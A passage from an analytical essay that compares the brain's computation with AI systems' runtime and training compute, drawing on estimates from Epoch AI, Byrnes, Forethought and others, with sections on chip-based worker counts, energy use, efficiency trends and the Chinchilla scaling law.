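These ratios also include the compute the brain uses for everything else it does, such as seeing and moving. Byrnes tries counting only the part that does what a language model does, which might be a tenth of the cortex, or 1e13 FLOP/s. A thought lasting 0.3 seconds then takes 3e12 FLOP. Byrnes compares this with the roughly 3e11 FLOP GPT-3 uses to process a token, which is a tenth as much. But treating one token as one thought is very loose, and a model that needs ten tokens to make the same progress would use as much compute as the brain.

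The strictest comparison holds quality equal. METR (2026) describes two ways to compare models whose scores rise with spending. One takes each model's score at a high budget, and the other fixes a score and finds the least spending that reaches it. Only the second measures runtime efficiency. If a model can't reach the fixed score at any budget, the runtime gap is undefined.

The compute needed for a given quality of work also varies widely between tasks. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any person, though that is far fewer than the roughly one billion synapses in a honey bee's brain by Byrnes's figures. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. But OpenAI's o3, in its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 per task on the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024, many of which people solve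 in minutes. Any single figure for the runtime gap is therefore an average over some mix of tasks, and the choice of mix can matter as much as the uncertainty about the brain's compute.

### How many people a chip can replace

Forecasters often express runtime efficiency as the number of AI workers a stock of chips could run. They usually count chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979e15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

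Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of digital workers starts from the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was thought to use for running models. These could perform about 1e25 FLOP a day, 12 percent of their theoretical maximum. Combining this with data on ChatGPT's usage, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

A person thinking for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so by token count GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. Measured by the work done on METR tasks, it would match that of 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 7 million people, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The equivalent workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

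Dividing the same 1e25 FLOP a day by the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s gives about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than the 7 million digital workers. A factor of three comes from working hours, because the brain calculation counts 24 hours of computation per worker, while a digital worker needs compute for only eight. The remaining factor of about 20 is the difference in runtime compute between GPT-5 and the brain. With 7 million workers sharing 1e25 FLOP a day, each uses 5e13 FLOP per second of work, compared with 1e15 for the brain.

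Other estimates are easier to compare when converted to the number of people, working around the clock, whose work one H100-equivalent could match. Milkweed calculates in the newsletter article *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. The copies would use 6 percent of the company's compute, or about a million H100-equivalents.

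| Estimate | People per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, chips at 12 percent of maximum | 0.24 |
| Milkweed | 2 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 5 |
| Dean, forecast for late 2027 | 50 |

Dean's figure is the highest partly because it compares systems running at the same speed rather than doing the same amount of work, and partly because it assumes large gains in software and chips designed for running models.

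The stock of chips has grown greatly since Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 44 percent of that compute ran models, the share Epoch AI assumed in its estimate, it could support 11 million GPT-5 workers. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the same number of workers per H100-equivalent, these could support about 220 million workers if all of them ran models and none were used for training or research.

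*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on a personal website, estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital workers. It assumes 100 tokens a second for each worker, which is close to the rate Epoch AI's median implies. But one of its three methods divides AI companies' revenue by the price of a digital worker, which measures how much work customers pay for rather than how much the chips could do.

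### Memory and bandwidth

The 12 percent in Epoch AI's estimate is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To generate a token, a chip first has to read the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips reads 576 terabytes a second, so the rack can read them all once in 0.87 milliseconds. In that time it could perform enough arithmetic for nearly 10,000 tokens.

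Providers therefore process many users' requests together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. But the rack must also fetch a separate record of each user's text so far, which grows as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 500 million a second. Part of this fortyfold drop comes from the extra computation needed to read the input and part from the time spent moving the longer records, neither of which is included in the formula of 2N FLOP per output token.

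Running a model faster takes more chip time per token, for the same reason. Dean considers a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 powerful chips designed for running models. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because the chips produce fewer tokens each time they read the parameters.

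The brain avoids most of this traffic because its synapses both store information and compute with it. Byrnes quotes an estimate that a graphics processor can perform about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, while in the brain the ratio is close to one. Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty for computers with a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich didn't have, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step.

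Memory is also the weakest part of Byrnes's case for the gaming card. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, despite its 1e14 synapses. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to read all of that information 100 times. In June 2024, after a reader pointed to people who have memorised thousands of books, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes but kept the original forecast. The card's memory holds only 24 gigabytes, so the larger amount would not fit. If an AI needed a byte for every synapse, storing it would take more than 4,000 cards.

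### Why energy is a different comparison

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and people often set this against the power of a data centre. For example, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025 would supply 95 million brains. The comparison is attractive because both sides can be measured, with no need to guess the brain's FLOP/s. But it combines the efficiency of the software with that of the hardware:

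energy gap = runtime gap × (brain's FLOP per joule ÷ chip's FLOP per joule)

If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. By Dean's figures, an H100 in a data centre performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and draws 1,000 watts, which is 1e12 FLOP per joule. The brain's hardware is therefore 50 times as efficient as the H100. The hypothetical model uses a fiftieth of the brain's computation at equal speed, so it would need 20 watts on H100s, the same as the brain.

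Real chips run well below their maximum. At the rate in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, the model would need about 80 watts. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, or 4 to 72 watts at 10 tokens a second.

If the brain's true rate were 1e17 FLOP/s instead, the runtime gap would fall from 1/50 to 1/5,000 and the brain's hardware advantage would rise from 50 to 5,000, but the energy gap would not change. So a gap in watts does not, by itself, show how much software could improve. A developer can also narrow the energy gap by using more efficient chips, without changing the software. Dean expects the Nvidia chips of 2027 to perform 1.81 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which would cut the same model's power use by 45 percent.

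AI can use far more energy than a brain without being expensive compared with people. A system that drew 1,000 times as much power as a brain would use 20 kilowatts, or about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How fast runtime efficiency is improving

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling. They multiplied the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by the token prices charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks cover science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. Because they priced the whole test rather than a single token, their estimate includes the cost of the extra tokens a model uses when it reasons at length, even if each token is cheap.

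Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because companies accepted lower profits. To exclude the effect of lower profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps prices near cost. For these models, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, better software accounts for a factor of about 3 a year.

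The 90 percent confidence intervals run from about 1.4 to 8, and there was too little data on software engineering for a separate estimate. When all open-weight models are included, not just those with the best performance for their price, the hardware-adjusted gain was 1.9-fold in mathematics, and there was no gain in science. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers of the other models were often aiming at something else, such as speed. Even so, the factor of 3 describes the best available model at each price rather than a typical one.

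The rate also varies with the level of performance. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores in science and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a factor of 3.22 a year, from the open-weight science result, as the closest available measure of runtime efficiency, but notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Although the price of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers built larger models that reason for longer.

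Serving more users at once or storing parameters in fewer bits also makes each token cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so a fall in price doesn't imply an equal fall in FLOP. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that such optimisations have a limit, since a chip can't be more than fully used and a parameter needs at least 1 bit. Starting from 12 percent use and 4-bit parameters, they could reduce the price by a factor of at most about 8 × 4 = 32. At 3-fold a year, they would reach that limit in about three years.

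Byrnes thinks most of the threefold gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on them improve too, and reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. This fits the faster fall in prices at high quality. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and mixtures of experts as possible causes of that fall, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

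If Byrnes is right, the decline in the compute needed to run a model depends on someone first training a larger one. A distilled model can have a very small runtime gap, but that gap excludes the compute used to train its teacher. The gains would also slow if the largest models stopped improving, because a small model can learn only so much from the same teacher.

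## Comparing the total compute spent on learning

The total compute spent on learning includes the compute used to train the teacher. This total is the figure forecasters most often use to judge how far AI software could improve. The hypothetical model's total is 240 times a person's, while the usual estimates for the more capable systems that forecasters have in mind are 10,000 or 100,000 times a person's.

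### Gaps of four and five orders of magnitude

The larger estimate dates from February 2025, well before OpenAI released a model called GPT-6. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which gave 1e29 FLOP, a gap of 5 OOMs. Forethought's August 2025 estimate for ASARA uses 1e28 FLOP, a gap of 4 OOMs.

Forethought calls this a toy calculation and widens the answer to between 2 and 6 OOMs, because both ASARA's training and the brain's computation are uncertain. That range may be too narrow, because uncertainty about the brain is enough to produce it. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, implies lifetime learning compute of 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, which is 2 to 6 OOMs less than ASARA's training even if that takes exactly 1e28 FLOP.

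The real GPT-6 used far less compute than the 1e29 FLOP Davidson and colleagues assumed. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 calculations for training GPT-6 Astra, about a hundredth of that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the run used more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. This is consistent with the Times figure, since 100,000 chips performing 1e15 useful FLOP/s each would reach 1e27 FLOP in about four months. Before Astra, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. The biggest training runs of 2026 are therefore about 3 OOMs above a human lifetime, rather than the 5 OOMs implied by Davidson and colleagues' assumption.

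Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would reach 1e28 FLOP in early 2028 and 1e29 in mid-2029. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site under construction in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train, so the site could perform about 4.5e27 FLOP a month. It would take just over two months to reach 1e28 FLOP and nearly two years to reach 1e29.

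Forethought's 1e28 is therefore a reasonable figure for a system trained in 2028. If AI can replace human researchers before then with a smaller training run, the gap at that point will be smaller.

### The premise about runtime

Both gaps measure training efficiency only if the AI matches a person while using the same amount of compute at runtime, because a model's ability depends on how much it computes while working. Suppose ASARA matches an expert only when it runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate. Limited to the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, it would do worse work than the expert, despite 1e28 FLOP of training. Matching the expert at that rate with the same software would take more training, so the gap in training efficiency would be larger than 4 OOMs. If ASARA needed only 1e14 FLOP/s to match the expert, its developer could have trained it less and compensated by using more compute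 at runtime, so the gap would be smaller.

The size of the correction depends on how much extra training makes up for a given cut in runtime compute. The table is based on the simplest assumption, that ten times as much training makes up for a tenfold cut in runtime compute. The real ratio varies between tasks and holds only within limits.

| System | Training FLOP | Gap if AI is 10 times better at runtime | Gap if equal | Gap if AI is 10 times worse |
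|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 2.4e26 | 1.4 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1e27 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ASARA, as Forethought assumes | 1e28 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-6, as imagined in early 2025 | 1e29 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

An error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s now affects the gap twice. If an ASARA matches an expert at 1e15 FLOP/s but the brain's true rate is only 1e14 FLOP/s, human lifetime learning compute falls to 1e23 FLOP, which raises the gap from 4 to 5 OOMs. The ASARA also needs ten times the brain's runtime compute, which raises the gap to 6 OOMs.

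### What belongs in the AI's total

The formula 6ND covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and its compute has to be counted separately. Generating an attempt at a problem takes 2N FLOP per token, and training on that attempt takes another 6N. If the developer of the hypothetical model collected 100 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each and trained on all of them, this stage would take 8e25 FLOP, a third as much as pretraining.

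Counting only pretraining compute can make software look better than it is. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. If only pretraining is counted, the models appear to have improved without any extra training compute.

Teacher models cause a similar problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, using 3 percent of the training compute. The usual count includes only the small model, which makes distillation look like a gain of more than thirtyfold. Including the teacher brings the total to 103 percent of BERT's training compute. A company that already owns the teacher can reasonably count only the small model, but a comparison with a brain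 that starts from scratch should count both.

When a teacher model writes synthetic training data, the total should include the compute used to write the data and to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with five times the hypothetical model's active parameters wrote a tenth of that model's training text. Writing it would take 4e25 FLOP, a sixth of the student's pretraining compute. If the teacher was trained on as much text as the student, its training would take 1.2e27 FLOP, five times the student's pretraining compute, though the developer could spread this over many students.

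People have teachers too, but including them adds only about 4 percent to the human total of 1e24 FLOP. A pupil who spends 14,000 hours at school in classes of 25 receives the equivalent of 560 hours of one teacher's time, or about 2e21 FLOP. If the pupil has 40 teachers, and each teaches 1,000 pupils over a career, the pupil's share of the compute spent on the teachers' own upbringing adds 4e22 FLOP.

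It is harder to decide whether to count failed runs and experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies use a lot of their compute to find out which training recipes work. The article quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who considers such tests essential before a long and expensive run. Epoch AI has compared developers' spending on research compute with the cost of their final training runs. It matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because developers use the compute months before a release. If a final run accounted for a fifth of the research compute, counting all of that compute would make the AI's total five times larger.

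An estimate of the compute needed to develop a new AI system should include the compute used for experiments, but a comparison with one person's learning should exclude it, along with the compute used by evolution.

### What belongs in the human total

Leaving out eight hours of sleep a day would reduce the 1e24 FLOP by a third, but the sleeping brain strengthens some memories of the day, so at least part of its computation is learning. Including or excluding sleep makes little difference to the comparison.

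Irrelevant learning matters more. Forethought points out that an expert in machine learning has spent at most eight hours a day, and probably far fewer, on focused study that helps with AI research. The rest of their learning was about other things, such as poetry and history. Forethought estimates that this makes the human total 3 to 10 times larger than it needed to be, but doesn't adjust the 1e24 figure. Instead, it counts the waste as one way AI could become more efficient than humans. A forecaster could do either, but doing both would count the same improvement twice. Adjusting only the human total would also be unfair, since the training data of a model built to do AI research also includes a lot of irrelevant text, such as recipes and football reports.

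Including evolution would reverse the result. About 1e11 people have ever been born. At 1e24 FLOP each, their brains performed 1e35 FLOP in total, ten million times as much as the assumed training of ASARA. This overestimates the human total, because many people died young, but it leaves out every earlier species.

The next table applies these choices one at a time to Forethought's estimate for ASARA. It assumes the 1e28 FLOP covers only pretraining, and adjusts the AI's total using the illustrative proportions above.

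| What the count includes | Training gap |
|---|---|
| Pretraining against 30 years of life | 4 OOMs |
| Reinforcement learning, at a third of pretraining | 4.1 |
| Experiments, at four times the final run | 4.7 |
| A teacher's training, at five times the student's | 4.8 |
| Human waking hours only | 4.2 |
| Relevant human learning only | 4.5 to 5 |
| The lives of everyone ever born | −7 |

### How researchers estimate progress in training efficiency

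A gap of 4 OOMs would matter less if better software were closing it quickly. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. They based this estimate, as most people in the field do, on models that developers had already trained.

There are two ways to estimate how quickly training compute efficiency improves. The first is to choose a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to their training compute over time. Because developers rarely publish training compute, the line may rest on a handful of models, and the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models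 alone would show efficiency improving fivefold a month, or about 240 million times a year.

The second is to use data from many models to fit an equation relating compute, date and ability. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

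Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, has since reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI (2026). Ho's best guess is now a tenfold gain a year when all training compute is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though Ho says the guess might be different on another day. The new figure is higher than the earlier estimate partly because it includes progress in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. For example, on some science and mathematics benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved as much as if they had used ten times the training compute.

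If efficiency rose tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released nearly six years after GPT-2, should use its compute about a million times more efficiently. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' broadly similar designs. Ho considers two explanations, one involving scale and the other data.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from. They replaced components of a small, modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the change of basic design, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings, because the effects of improvements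 that look independent partly overlap.

The basic design had changed from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory, while a transformer compares each token directly with earlier ones. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. If this trend continues to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as the transformer.

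The other change that mattered more at larger scale was in how developers divided extra compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of it into larger models. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. This correction contributed a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

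Multiplied together, these account for a roughly 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction supply 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude in the reconstructed gain, or 88 percent.

Such gains can look like steady invention when there is none. A developer that switched to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarged its training runs would have kept increasing its advantage over the LSTM. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models rises by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer at every size. At a fixed 1e16 FLOP, better algorithms may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware improved. If this pattern holds, AI systems that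 had to improve software on fixed hardware would lose a major source of past gains.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope would change the total a lot. The finding that most of the gain came from two changes is more robust, since it still holds if the difference in slope between the two designs is 25 percent larger or smaller.

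### Progress with the data held fixed

Byrnes reaches an even lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Apart from the transformer and its correct scaling, Byrnes thinks all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have gained less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. Mixtures of experts account for perhaps a factor of 3, several smaller components for at most 1.5, and other tricks for 2. These numbers are informed guesses, and Byrnes has no experience training language models.

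In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the gain at about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40 percent because they are hard to connect. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, their work is valuable, but the benefit already appears in the growth of the company's compute.

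The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, provides cleaner data. Competitors use eight H100 chips to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Each record comes with a full description of the method. The text collection and model size are fixed, so the gains can't come from better data or greater scale. Training efficiency on this task improved about 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6-fold a year, almost all of it from needing fewer operations rather than from using the chips better. Some of the techniques work only at this size, so even this rate may overstate the gains that carry over to large models.

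The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat, a small open project that matches it on tests of reasoning and knowledge, costs $73. Byrnes suggests splitting this 600-fold fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for using the chips more fully and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, but it shows that training costs can fall this much even if learning algorithms improve slowly.

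### How much comes from better data

Patel and Han tested the role of data directly for Dwarkesh Podcast (2026). They took open training recipes and public text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

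The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the pages that improve a model most. Changing both the text and the recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or 15 over the six years. If the two separate savings, 12-fold and 3.7-fold, were independent, together they would give a 44-fold saving. The actual saving was only a third of that, so these improvements overlap as well.

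Data quality may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost any text, and very strict filtering would leave it with too little to train on. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of text collections at 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the makers of the best new one claimed a factor of 10. Better recipes also keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that the experiment could not measure. On the other hand, Patel and Han tested only public text, not the expert examples that leading companies buy.

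The final table shows how long it would take to close a gap of 4 OOMs at each rate, if that rate stayed constant. It is not a forecast, because gains get harder to find and AI may speed up the search for them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to gain 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2026 | All training, including better data | 10 (2 to 50) | 4 (2 to 13) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, including data and scale | 2.8 | 9 |
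| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms, including gains from scale | 2.1 | 12 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 20 |
| Patel and Han | Data and recipe together, small models | 1.57 | 20 |
| Byrnes | Core algorithms since the transformer | about 1.3 | 35 |
| Patel and Han | Recipe alone, small models | 1.24 | 43 |

All these gains reduce the compute needed for training, so the kind of gain doesn't matter to a developer, but it does matter for a comparison with the brain. A student may learn calculus twice as fast from an excellent textbook as from a bad one without having a better brain. Similarly, an AI trained on carefully selected text, worked solutions and the output of stronger models could reach a person's ability with 1e24 FLOP even if its learning algorithm were much worse than the brain's. The training gap would then be zero OOMs, though the AI might still learn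 far less than a person from the same books.

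## Trading data, training compute and runtime compute against one another

Developers can often reach a given level of ability by using more of one resource and less of another. A larger model needs less text than a smaller one but takes more compute to run. Shrinking the model past a certain point also increases the training compute it needs. Methods that learn more from each page of text usually do more computation on that page. An advance in sample efficiency can therefore reduce training compute efficiency, runtime efficiency or both.

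### The Chinchilla law

For language models, some of these exchange rates can be calculated. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind work that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a loss of 1.87 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 percent. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and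 B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants worse. They implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants agree with 20:

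E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658

With these constants, the hypothetical model with 1e12 parameters trained on 4e13 tokens has a loss of 1.87. The table shows other combinations of size and data that give the same loss.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e11 | 2.0e15 | 3.6e27 | 6e11 |
| 5e11 | 1.6e14 | 4.8e26 | 1e12 |
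| 1e12 (hypothetical model) | 4e13 | 2.4e26 | 2e12 |
| 1.5e12 (cheapest to train) | 2.4e13 | 2.2e26 | 3e12 |
| 1e13 | 7.9e12 | 4.8e26 | 2e13 |
| 1e14 (as many as the brain's synapses) | 4.8e12 | 2.9e27 | 2e14 |

All six models predict text equally well. The one with as many parameters as the brain has synapses needs an eighth as much text as the hypothetical model, but 12 times as much compute to train and 100 times as much to run. At 10 tokens a second, it would use 2e15 FLOP/s, twice the central estimate for the brain. Halving the hypothetical model's runtime compute would take four times as much text and twice as much training compute. A model with fewer than about 2.2e11 parameters could not predict text this well with any amount of training text.

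The top and bottom rows are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the models in the original experiments, and the formula is least accurate when size and data are far out of proportion. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) traced these errors to the assumption that the two terms are independent. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a power, which reduces the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. It can also change the best balance between size and data. For one set of models, at ten times the compute of the largest runs, the two formulas gave values for the best number of tokens per parameter that differed tenfold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original guidance for the middle of the range.

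### How much data unlimited size can save

Under the formula, making a model larger reduces the text it needs only up to a limit, so even a very large model may not be able to learn from as little as a person does.

Suppose a developer has trained a model compute-optimally, which means that no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same 6ND. Making the model 1 percent larger and the data 1 percent smaller keeps the compute the same. It lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the optimum these two changes cancel:

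α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. If the model became infinitely large, the size term would vanish. The data term could then grow to fill the whole amount without any increase in loss. The smaller dataset D′ that produces this satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the corrected constants, this is 2.05 to the power of 2.73, or 7.1, so an infinitely large model needs about a seventh of the data. The original constants give 8.5. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text, and its exponents also give 7.1. The extra power in the version by Videau and colleagues cancels out, so the same expression applies, and their exponents give values between 2.6 and 8.6.

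In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this limit to answer people who expect larger models to reach human sample efficiency. Patel estimates that making a model infinitely large would reduce the data it needs about tenfold, while the gap between models and humans is a factor of thousands to millions, and concludes that humans must be on a different scaling curve. The hypothetical model has slightly more data than is optimal, so infinite size would reduce its data needs by a factor of 12, and its data gap would fall from a factor of 200,000 to about 17,000.

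This is a strong argument against relying on size alone, and it holds with different constants. But the formula describes one way of training, in which a model reads fresh text once with the usual settings. We can infer little from it about what a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and a lot of spare compute.

### The brain as an undertrained model

The same formula has led some people to the opposite conclusion, that the brain's learning is very wasteful. At 20 data points per parameter, a network with 1e14 synapses should learn from 2e15 data points. At one data point per second, that would take 63 million years. A person gets about 1e9 seconds, so Forethought describes the brain as severely undertrained and asks how much compute a learner with a better balance of parameters and data would need.

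The calculation has three steps:

1. Put N = 1e14 and D = 1e9 into the formula. The size term is 0.0065 and the data term is 1.064, for a total of 1.07 and a loss of 2.89.
2. Split the total of 1.07 in the compute-optimal proportion. This gives a size term of 0.549 and a data term of 0.522.
3. Find the size and data that produce those terms. They are 2.9e8 parameters and 7.0e9 tokens, and 6ND is 1.2e19 FLOP.

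Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded constants give 1.3e19 FLOP. Either figure is nearly 5 orders of magnitude below the brain's 1e24 FLOP. Forethought first estimated a gain of over 5 orders of magnitude from a chart, then 4.5 using code that Besiroglu wrote for the purpose. It counts this gain as one way AI could become more efficient than people, but warns that the brain may scale quite differently.

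The parameter count in the third step is a reason to doubt that the brain is on this curve. According to the formula, a thirty-year-old is equivalent to a language model with about 300 million parameters, little more than twice the size of the one in the NanoGPT speedrun. A single H100 chip doing 4e14 useful FLOP/s could train it in eight and a half hours. Models of this size write grammatical sentences but soon become incoherent, and none could do a skilled job. If the brain were on the curve, people would be far less able than they are.

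People are worse at guessing the next token than the language models of 2022, so a person's loss on text may well match that of a small model. If so, loss is a bad measure of human ability, and a model with the same loss would still lack most of what a person can do. Either way, the calculation doesn't show that 1.2e19 FLOP could produce a mind like ours.

The answer also depends almost entirely on D, and so on what counts as a data point, because the size term for the brain is less than 1 percent of the total. The table repeats the calculation with two other counts of human data.

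| What counts as a data point | Data points | Equivalent model's parameters | Its training FLOP | Saving on 1e24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to adulthood | 2e8 | 5.4e7 | 4.6e17 | 6.3 OOMs |
| Seconds, to age 30 | 1e9 | 2.9e8 | 1.2e19 | 4.9 OOMs |
| Sensory tokens, to adulthood | 1e11 | 3.4e10 | 1.3e23 | 0.9 OOMs |

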